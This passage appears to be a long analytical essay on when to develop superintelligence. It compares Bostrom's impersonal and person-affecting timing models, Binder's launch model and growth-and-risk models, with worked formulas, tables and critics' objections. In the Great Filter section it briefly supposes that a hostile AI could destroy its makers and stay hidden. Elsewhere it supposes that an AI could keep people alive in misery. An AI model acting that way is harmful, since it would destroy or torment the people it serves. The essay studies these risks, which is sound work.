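An advanced civilization could settle other star systems and live on energy that now goes to waste. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each life lasted a century, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion (10¹³) fewer possible lives.

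Simulated minds would make the loss far greater. Bostrom cites an estimate that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷. That allows 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. He puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. (The division gives something closer to 3 × 10²⁸, but his argument only needs the number to be huge.)

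Bostrom argues that this seemingly overwhelming case for speed is really a case for safety, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could plausibly cause would use up very little of that time. Suppose that a settled future would last one billion years, each as good as the next. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, and raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would add about as much in expectation. So a one-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of about ten million years, or more if the future is longer. Bostrom therefore thinks that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare can simply aim to minimize existential risk.

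Bostrom's conclusion has changed how people use his title. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, notes that Bostrom meant the loss from settling space late, but writers now usually mean the loss from never settling it.

The paper's conclusion is less clear for someone who counts only people already alive. If none of them could live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that some of them would live that long, and the benefit to them might be astronomical. On this view, people have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before space is settled, so speed matters much more.

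### What the ten million years depends on

Bostrom's figure depends on counting distant years as much as near ones. He says his conclusion could still hold with some discounting of the future, but the rate would have to be very low. If a good outcome loses 1% of its value for each year it is postponed, raising the chance of success from 90% to 91% is worth a delay of only about 1.1 years. At a discount rate of one in a million per year, the same increase is worth about 11,000 years. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, so the objection matters more to an economist than to Bostrom's intended reader.

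Thorstad questions whether the future would be so long. In *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Harris reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, it can expect to last about five centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then add about 1% of that, or five years. The same cut would add ten million years only if the risk fell almost to zero after the present period.

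Superintelligence is supposed to cause that fall in risk by removing the other existential risks. So the ten-million-year figure fits the AI transition better than most dangers, but only if a successful transition makes humanity safe for a very long time.

### The general pace of progress

If lost time hardly matters, delay is good or bad mainly because of its effect on risk. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assessed the general pace of progress by comparing risks. He judged the present state risk low enough that having more time to prepare for the AI transition mattered more than shortening exposure to it.

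Faster progress can also improve preparation for AI. Better computers made the internet possible, and the internet helped people who worry about AI find one another. Bostrom replied that computers are probably already good enough for this. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei objects that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have said the same about their own machines and been wrong. That is a fair warning about predicting which inventions will be useful, but it doesn't establish whether their benefits would arrive before AI does.

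### When to stop waiting

In 2021 Damon Binder built a simple model of this trade-off. He trained as a physicist and was a research scholar at FHI before joining the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in 2022, according to his staff profile there, *Damon Binder*.

Binder assumes that people can build a superintelligence whenever they choose. If it does what they intend, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to maximize the chance of the good outcome, so what happens during the wait doesn't count.

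Let *h* be the background existential hazard per year and *p* the risk that launching a superintelligence would cause extinction. Safety research shrinks *p* at a rate *r*. The chance of surviving *t* years without AI is e^(−*ht*), so the chance of a good outcome from launching after *t* years is e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk remaining at launch.

Now consider waiting slightly longer, by a time d*t*. Some other catastrophe might happen first, with probability *h* d*t*, but this loses a good outcome only if the AI would have worked. The expected loss is therefore *h*(1 − *p*) d*t*. In the same time, safety research lowers the AI risk by *rp* d*t*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and the time to launch is when the two are equal:

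*p*/(1 − *p*) = *h*/*r*

Suppose the AI risk is 20% today, research cuts it by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. A 10% yearly fall corresponds to a continuous rate *r* of about 0.105, so *h*/*r* is about 0.0095. People should launch when the AI risk reaches about 0.94%, which takes about 29 years. Waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 96%. By the estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, that gain is worth more than 100 million years of delay, so Binder can safely leave out the lives lost during a 29-year wait.

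The answer depends heavily on the background hazard:

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| 0.036% | 39 years | 0.34% | 98.3% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.94% | 96.2% |
| 0.5% | 14 years | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84.4% |
| 2.7% or more | None | 20% | 80% |

The second row uses Ord's 2020 estimates for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, spread evenly over a century. These estimates would justify a delay ten years longer than the one in the main example.

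Getting the date slightly wrong does little harm. With a hazard of 0.1%, launching after 20 years gives a 95.6% chance of a good outcome, and launching after 40 gives 95.8%. Launching at once lowers that chance by 16 points. The first ten years of waiting provide about three quarters of the possible gain, so someone who doubts that the world could wait 29 years still has a strong reason to favor waiting ten.

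The steady 10% improvement is harder to defend. If research cut the AI risk by only 1% a year, the best wait would be about 79 years, and the chance of a good outcome would still reach only 84%. Below about 0.4% a year, waiting would not be worthwhile. Progress could also stall, since researchers may need to study a real AGI before they can learn to make one safe.

Binder also assumes that humanity can choose the launch date. In practice, waiting 29 years would require nearly halting AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the date of an AI milestone when the available resources grow exponentially and developers put a constant share of them into research. Under this formula, halving the share postpones the milestone by at most the time the resources take to double. If the resources double every year, developers would have to cut the share by a factor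 of at least 2²⁹, or more than 500 million, to postpone the milestone by 29 years.

Not everyone would want to wait as long. Binder points out that a government cares about its own survival, and it could lose a war that humanity survives. A government that put its own hazard at 1% a year would launch after 8 years, with an AI risk of 8.7%. He warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by making AI safe enough for such a government to launch but not safe enough for the world. In the model, though, the same government would soon launch anyway, once ordinary progress had lowered the risk to its threshold. The warning matters mainly if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government from launching in the meantime.

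### If a catastrophe awaits everyone

Kenzi Amodei's argument from the empty sky is a reason to think the background hazard is higher than Bostrom assumed. The Great Filter is the unknown obstacle that stops nearly all stars from producing a visible civilization.

One way of reasoning about our own position makes a future filter more likely. Far more planets reach our stage if the filter comes after it than if it comes before. A future filter therefore means many more observers in our situation, and we are more likely to be among them. This step is controversial because it treats a theory as more likely to be true if it implies more observers.

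Readers raised two other problems in the discussion of *Superintelligence 27*. Amodei assumed that a hostile AI would spread visibly through space, but it could destroy its makers and then stay at home, so AI itself could be the filter. The known risks also do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which makes it more likely that the filter is in our past.

A filter that stops almost every civilization is also a poor reason to hurry, because some of the civilizations it stopped presumably hurried too. A 10% chance that humanity is doomed whatever it does multiplies the chance of success by 0.9 for every launch date, so the best wait is still 29 years. The filter matters for timing only if an early superintelligence would escape it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true hazard is 5% a year and that superintelligence would end it, and a 90% chance that the hazard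 is only 0.1% a year. The best wait then falls to about 18 years, which is still a long delay.

### If growth buys safety

Binder's calculation keeps the hazard constant, but economic growth might lower it. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled a society in which existential risk rises and then falls as people get richer, an inverted U shape that economists call a Kuznets curve. At first, the economy is advanced enough to threaten everyone but not rich enough to spend much on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can raise the yearly danger and still lower the total risk, because people live through fewer dangerous years before they put safety first.

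Aschenbrenner was at Columbia University, and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute separate from FHI, published his paper. FHI helped fund the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which credits Bostrom with making one of its points informally in 2014.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model state risk by assuming that the yearly hazard of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The chance of survival then depends on the area under a graph of the hazard over time. Faster progress shrinks this area by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. If the area is infinite, catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration cannot change that, but a permanent one can sometimes make the area finite. They conclude that, in this model, acceleration can improve the chance of survival but cannot reduce it. Permanent stagnation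 makes catastrophe certain if any hazard remains, however small.

They then add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. Long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. In their illustrative simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

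This benefit is small compared with the risks of the AI transition. If the leap also raised a separate AI risk from 10% to 11%, it would achieve nothing. In the example of the 29-year wait, the first ten years of safety research cut the AI risk from 20% to 7%, so losing them would do far more harm than the leap does good. The growth argument therefore works best when faster growth brings safety research forward as much as it brings AI forward.

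Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognize that their result is weaker for transition risk, their term for what Bostrom calls step risk. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people introduce it, acceleration doesn't change the total risk. If introducing several at once is more dangerous than introducing them one after another, acceleration raises the total risk unless policy responds.

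An ideal planner would take more precautions during a period of rapid change. In their model, this can make acceleration safer overall even when haste itself is dangerous. The result relies partly on precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as testing waste water for new pathogens. They point out that the result doesn't apply to safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. AI safety looks like a mixture of both kinds of precaution, since a general method might help every developer, but each new model still needs its own tests.

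A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, took this as a reason to reject pauses in technology. But the blog also quotes the paper's caveat that faster growth can increase transition risk, so the safest rate may have an upper limit. A world can also slow down one dangerous technology without stagnating permanently.

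According to the *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But he objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model comes from consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers him because the danger in it rises with technology. The larger difficulty is that they still assume a planner who sets good policy. They accept that slowing down can be safer if policy fails badly enough for long enough.

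A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion, argued that fear of conquest may lead countries to spend money on war and dangerous technology, however rich they are. Two rich governments racing to build AI could therefore neglect safety even if both wanted it.

A reader in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested flattening the curve by spending more of society's resources on safety without slowing growth. This suggestion fits the model well and seems a better use of its central idea than speeding everything up.

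### If values change during the wait

Binder counts every successful launch as equally good, but a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could be used for good or terrible purposes. If governments became more tyrannical during a delay, or the wrong group took the lead in AI, a successful launch could be worth less even if the delay had reduced the technical risk.

If the expected value of success falls by a fraction *d* each year, the rule becomes *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h* + *d*)/*r*. With the figures from the main example, a decline of 0.1% a year shortens the best wait from 29 years to about 23, and a decline of 1% a year shortens it to about 7.

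The same reasoning supports a longer wait if people expect values to improve. An improvement of 0.1% a year would cancel the background hazard, and under the formula it would then be worth waiting for as long as the improvement continued. History gives no reliable rate. Many countries abolished slavery in the nineteenth century, but totalitarian governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth. Anyone who argues for hurrying because values will worsen should explain why they expect decline in the next few decades in particular, and why today's AI developers and governments can be trusted more than their successors.

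In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expected that AI would advance faster if developers shared more of their code and research. He also expected closer competition, which would make a developer who slowed down to take precautions more likely to lose the race. He thought the long-term value of openness might depend on whether the aim was to benefit the present generation, which gains from getting AI sooner, or future generations, who depend more on the transition to AI going well. Sharing safety methods seemed good for both groups.

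## How much delay is worth when only people alive now count

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because by default almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. Future generations don't share this reason to hurry. He worked out how much speed the perspective favours in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, two years after FHI closed.

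Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, how fast the disease is progressing and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

### Launching now or never

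In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.) He assumes that if superintelligence is launched, medicine would give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

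If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97.1%. At a 90% risk of extinction, the average person could expect 140 more years instead of 40.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. If it added only 20 years, for a total of 60, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 66.7%.

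Some readers took the 97% figure as Bostrom's view of an acceptable risk, and he replied that he didn't mean it that way. The model compares launching with never launching, so it doesn't justify taking a high risk when a few years of safety research would reduce it.

### The rule for when to launch

His second model adds the option of waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *p* the risk that a launch kills everyone. As in Binder's model, safety research shrinks *p* at a rate *r*.

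Now consider somebody who is alive and could wait slightly longer, by a time d*t*. Waiting has three effects on the years they can expect to live:

- They live for an extra d*t* before the launch.
- The risk falls by *rp* d*t*. Success is worth 1/*m*₁ years, so this adds *rp* d*t*/*m*₁.
- They may die before the launch, with probability *m*₀ d*t*, and miss an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years.

The time to launch is when the gains equal the loss, so that 1 + *rp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁. Solving for the risk gives Bostrom's rule:

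*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 18.6%. People should wait about 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If the risk is already below 18.6%, they should launch at once.

Binder's impersonal calculation also started from a 20% risk that fell by 10% a year, but there the best wait was 29 years. His rule can be rewritten as *p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*), which is almost the same as Bostrom's rule, with the background existential hazard *h* in place of the individual death rate. Nearly all of the difference in the best wait comes from that substitution. Each year of waiting has a 0.1% chance of losing the future in Binder's example, compared with a 2.5% chance that a person in Bostrom's model loses theirs. The self-interested government in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment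 Risk* launches early for the same reason.

The best wait also depends on how quickly safety improves:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

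Fast progress shortens the wait because the research is soon done, but slow progress can shorten it too, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. In the first row, ten years of research would reduce a 50% risk of extinction only to about 45%, and 22% of the people in the model would die in the meantime, so they do better to accept the 50% risk immediately.

Bostrom also considers the case where safety makes no progress, so the choice is again between launching now and never launching. Without discounting, this is the only case in which he finds an immediate launch best when the risk is 95%.

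### More deaths than there really are

These results depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which is much higher than the real one. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. At 2.5%, about 560,000 people would die every day.

An average of 40 remaining years is compatible with the lower rate because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's model spreads their deaths evenly over time, so it makes the first years of a delay look more than three times as deadly as they would be. The timing rule depends on the death rate when the decision is made, so it is easy to see what other rates would do. These figures assume that the risk falls by 10% a year and that the death rate stays constant:

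| Yearly death rate | Roughly who has it | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76% | The world's population today | 6.1% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 1% | A 60-year-old in a rich country | 8.0% | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% | The average person in Bostrom's model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 10% | Somebody in their late eighties | 48.3% | None | 4 months |

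The first row slightly overstates the wait, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. With that correction, the best wait from a 20% risk is about ten years, compared with months under a less realistic death rate. From the person-affecting perspective, the best wait is still shorter than the 29 years in Binder's example, but by much less than Bostrom's figures imply.

### Whether success would mean 1,400 years

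Several commenters called the 1,400 years arbitrary. Some thought that people would live far longer after a successful launch, for example by copying their minds onto computers. Bostrom left out such possibilities to be conservative. Including them would hardly matter, since the timing rule is sensitive to this number only when it is small:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait from 20% |
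|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 11.5% | 5 years |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19.2% | 5 months |

The bottom two rows require medicine that stops ageing, which nobody has shown to be possible in people. A superintelligence would probably be very good at biology, but some of the damage might still be hard to reverse. Even a good treatment would have to go through trials and reach billions of patients. If that took ten years, 22% of the people in the model would die before getting it. This would make a launch less valuable but wouldn't change the best date much, because the ten years would follow the launch whenever it happened.

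Another assumption is that everybody gets the treatment. If only 10% of people did and the rest kept their 40 years, launching now would raise average life expectancy at risks below about 77%. If only 1% did, the limit would be about 25%, and almost all the extra years would go to that 1%, though everybody would share the risk.

Death may also not be the worst outcome. Commenters pointed out that an AI, or people who controlled one, could keep others alive in misery. A 10% chance of 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good would cancel out a 10% chance of 1,400 years of ordinary life. Launching would still be better than never launching if success were likely, but the danger would be a reason to wait longer if research could reduce it.

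### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model treats a year of life in the year 3000 as worth as much as one today. Bostrom relaxes this and two other assumptions. These are his results when the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row adding to the one above:

| Assumption | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
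| Later years count 3% less for each year of waiting | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the long life that a successful launch would bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 of today's years, while the ordinary 40 are worth 18. A successful launch then makes the future 1.8 times as valuable instead of 35 times. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%, a much bigger change than any in the table.

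Some of the resulting waits are so long that they amount to never launching. With 3% discounting, a 99% starting risk and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 825 years. At the model's death rate, only about nine people alive today would still be living by then.

The better life would be after the launch, the more risk people would accept, but only up to a limit. Even if the future were almost infinitely good, they would wait for a high risk to fall, because they would mainly want the best chance of reaching that future. With 3% discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, they would never launch at a risk above about 34%.

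The prospect of better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the improvement soon. If the risk starts at 50% and life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the optimal wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. To represent this caution, Bostrom values a life of *L* discounted, quality-adjusted years at *L*^0.74, an exponent he takes from health economics research. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so someone would want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking the bet. This is fairly mild caution. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would still be worth about 14 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall only from 97% to 93%.

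The economist Charles Jones reached a related result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, Jones considers a planner who can run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. At 1% a year, for example, the total risk over 40 years would be 33%. How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also reduces mortality, the planner should accept a much higher total risk.

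The combination makes sense, since a rich person may care little about a second house but still want another healthy decade. It also suggests that the case for accepting large risks depends mostly on longer life, and that faster growth alone would justify much less risk. The two models describe different kinds of risk. Jones's planner faces a state risk and can limit it by switching the AI off in time, while the launch in Bostrom's model is a step risk and cannot be reversed.

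### Who would want an earlier launch

People of different ages would disagree about the best date for superintelligence even if they agreed on every fact. Somebody in their late eighties might reasonably accept a 40% risk to get it immediately. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone, so they would lose very little by waiting a few years.

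Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and many would die before the odds improved. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor an earlier launch than counting everybody equally. He gives no figures for this, so it is hard to tell whether the difference would be months or years.

People in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom argues that this doesn't give them more reason to wait, because poverty also shortens life. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, but it still favours rich countries.

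It is less obvious that old people are worse off than young people, since they have already lived more years even though they have fewer left. Bostrom doubts that past years should count against them. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, unless one of them gets the only dose of a drug that would let that person live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years so far.

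Bostrom takes more seriously the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. On this view, a 1,400-year life is not much better than a normal one, and an early launch could deprive young people of their seventy years, so the best date would be significantly later. He suspects that the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the years they have left, but weaker evidence that they would value a nine-hundredth year.

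### If people would live longer anyway

The person-affecting case for speed is weaker if people are likely to get much longer lives without AI, as Katja Grace pointed out in her 2015 reading guide to Bostrom's book. Under the timing rule, if other advances doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the threshold would fall from 18.6% to 10%, and the best wait starting from a 20% risk would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years.

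Bostrom accepts the point, and notes that it applies even if people only expect such advances. If they became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch in 50 years. Waiting that long would then carry about the same risk of death as a 9.5-year wait does now.

He also models a sudden change in mortality when AGI becomes available. This version has 3% discounting except where the table gives another rate, and it assumes that AGI is available now and that safety research goes fastest at the start:

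| Risk when AGI becomes available | Death rate stays at 1 in 40 | Falls to 1 in 1,400 | Falls to 1 in 1,400, with 1.5% discounting | Rises to 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

People in this model eventually launch even when ordinary mortality is close to zero, because they expect life to be twice as good afterwards and don't want to wait too long for the improvement. In the basic model, which counts only length of life, they would have no reason to launch.

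Bostrom thinks mortality is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or raise the danger of a major war, while new medicines would need long trials. His view seems right for the first few years but less convincing for the longer waits, which would give medicine decades to improve.

One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely life extension is without superintelligence. The criticism is fair, since that likelihood could change the best date by years. Bostrom replied that technical progress against ageing has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He agreed that faster progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait acceptable.

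Others asked about cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, someone who died during a delay might still benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but few people sign up. Cryonics would therefore change the best date for a few individuals but hardly affect the average.

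### What living people want

Most of the criticism concerns what the models leave out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that most people's preferences are very different from a wish to maximize their own years of healthy life. He expects that an average person, asked whether they would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would accept the trade.

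Commenters similarly objected that many living people want their children to have happy lives, humanity to continue, and the world to remain one they can understand. A calculation that claims to serve those people should presumably count these wishes, even if it gives no separate weight to people who don't yet exist.

Bostrom reasons in the paper that the effects of family ties roughly cancel, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. But a wish for humanity to survive has no opposing wish to cancel it. Bostrom told the commenters that this wish belongs in an analysis from the impersonal perspective. That division is convenient, but it leaves out something many existing people care about.

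He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change. A commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out, and the models need the second, stronger assumption.

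Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anybody builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery makes the omission conspicuous, because a surgeon normally asks the patient first, and this operation would have eight billion patients, including those who had refused it. When a commenter raised a related point, Bostrom answered that the outcome will probably not come from a fully legitimate process, so the useful question is which way to nudge it. This may be realistic, but it doesn't settle whether a developer is entitled to go ahead.

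### People who do not exist yet

One well-known difficulty for the person-affecting perspective is the non-identity problem. Suppose an early launch would leave the people of 2150 oppressed but with lives just worth living, while a later launch would lead to different people with much better lives. The early launch harms none of the oppressed, because they would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with what happens to them.

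Defenders of the view reply that creating happy people is not obviously a duty, especially while existing people are suffering. They can also point to uncomfortable results of the opposing view. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a ten-million-year delay could be worth accepting if it made a good future one percentage point more likely, even though everyone now alive would die before that future arrived.

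A commenter found another awkward result in one of the paper's footnotes. Bostrom says there that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. In the basic model, an 18.6% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of 18.6% of people, about 1.5 billion, with long lives for the rest. Most of us would regard the certain deaths as an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it might leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that people may also object to unequal outcomes, not only to unequal chances. That could explain why the certain deaths seem so much worse, but it doesn't make the gamble acceptable.

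Another commenter worried that following the models could postpone a launch forever, because each new generation might calculate that it should wait three more years. The basic model avoids this because the threshold stays the same from year to year while the risk falls towards it. Endless postponement could become a problem if healthy middle-aged people always made the decision, since they have decades left to live and can wait.

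Bostrom told the commenters that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, but that it might deserve some influence alongside other theories. The paper leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as AI systems with moral status and civilizations elsewhere in the universe. He had also planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective, but says in an opening note that this work "might never get done". He adds that the paper's conclusions do not by themselves support any particular policy.

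Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack, and holds him responsible for which analysis he chose to publish first. The second charge seems too harsh, since Bostrom had published the impersonal case for safety over speed in 2003. The first has some merit, because although Bostrom states the paper's scope near the beginning and again at the start of its conclusions, he words the comparison with surgery as a general truth, and people could easily quote that line on its own.

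Giving future generations even a little weight changes the answer a lot. One commenter adapted Bostrom's basic model to suppose that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the purely selfish choice is to wait 8 months and launch at a risk of 18.6%, with an average life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to accept about 1,010 years could wait nearly 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6.4%.

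## Whether to pause before or after AI is capable enough

The basic timing formula assumes that safety research progresses at the same rate every year. If researchers could learn much more once AGI existed, the timing of a pause would matter as well as its length. In the second half of his 2026 paper, Bostrom concludes that it is often best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

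### Two phases of safety work

In Bostrom's model, phase 1 lasts until somebody has an AGI ready to deploy, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. In phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that their methods will carry over to a design nobody knows yet. In phase 2, they have the real system to experiment on and can adjust it while slowly raising its capabilities. Bostrom expects a burst of progress that slows down as researchers use up the easier problems. He divides phase 2 into four stages:

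| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in the risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% | – |

The first two stages take about sixteen months and remove nearly half the risk, while the next five years remove much less. The rates are illustrative guesses.

The next table shows two of his scenarios, and in both the risk falls by 10% a year during stage 2c. AGI is ready now in one scenario and due in five years in the other, where the risk also falls by 10% a year until then. The starting risk is the risk of launching an AGI today. The last column applies if people can also bring AGI forward.

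| Starting risk | AGI ready now: best pause | AGI due in five years: best pause after it arrives | AGI due in five years, but people can hurry it: best launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.5 months | 4.7 years before AGI was due |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.6 months | 3.7 years before |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 1.3 years | 11 months before |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 3 years | 3 years after |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years after |

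At a starting risk of 20%, the last column means getting AGI at once, five years early, and then pausing for 1.3 years.

Many of the best pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when one of Bostrom's stages ends and safety progress slows. The finding that a pause should be short therefore depends heavily on his assumption that the period of fast safety progress is brief.

The advice to hurry is weaker than the advice to pause. At a starting risk of 20%, the fast path leads to a launch after 1.3 years at a risk of about 10.5%, and the slow path to a launch after 5.3 years at about 8.2%. At the model's death rate of 2.5% a year, about 13% of people now alive would die before or during the launch on the fast path, compared with 20% on the slow one. At the real death rate of 0.76%, the figures are 11.3% and 11.9%, so most of the advantage disappears. Hurrying would then appeal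 mainly to people impatient for a better life. From the impersonal perspective, the slow path is better, even with four more years of background risk at 0.1% a year. But both the impersonal perspective and that of people now alive can support a pause once AGI exists.

### Letting test results decide

A fixed pause makes sense if people know how dangerous the AGI is when it arrives. In Bostrom's next model, people don't know this, and the risk at that point is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of *r* fails with probability *r*.

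Before any test, the average risk is 50%. If researchers tested the system immediately, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then a policy that responds to evidence: launch once the results are good enough, and otherwise keep working. These are Bostrom's averages for the same two scenarios, with the pause counted from the arrival of AGI:

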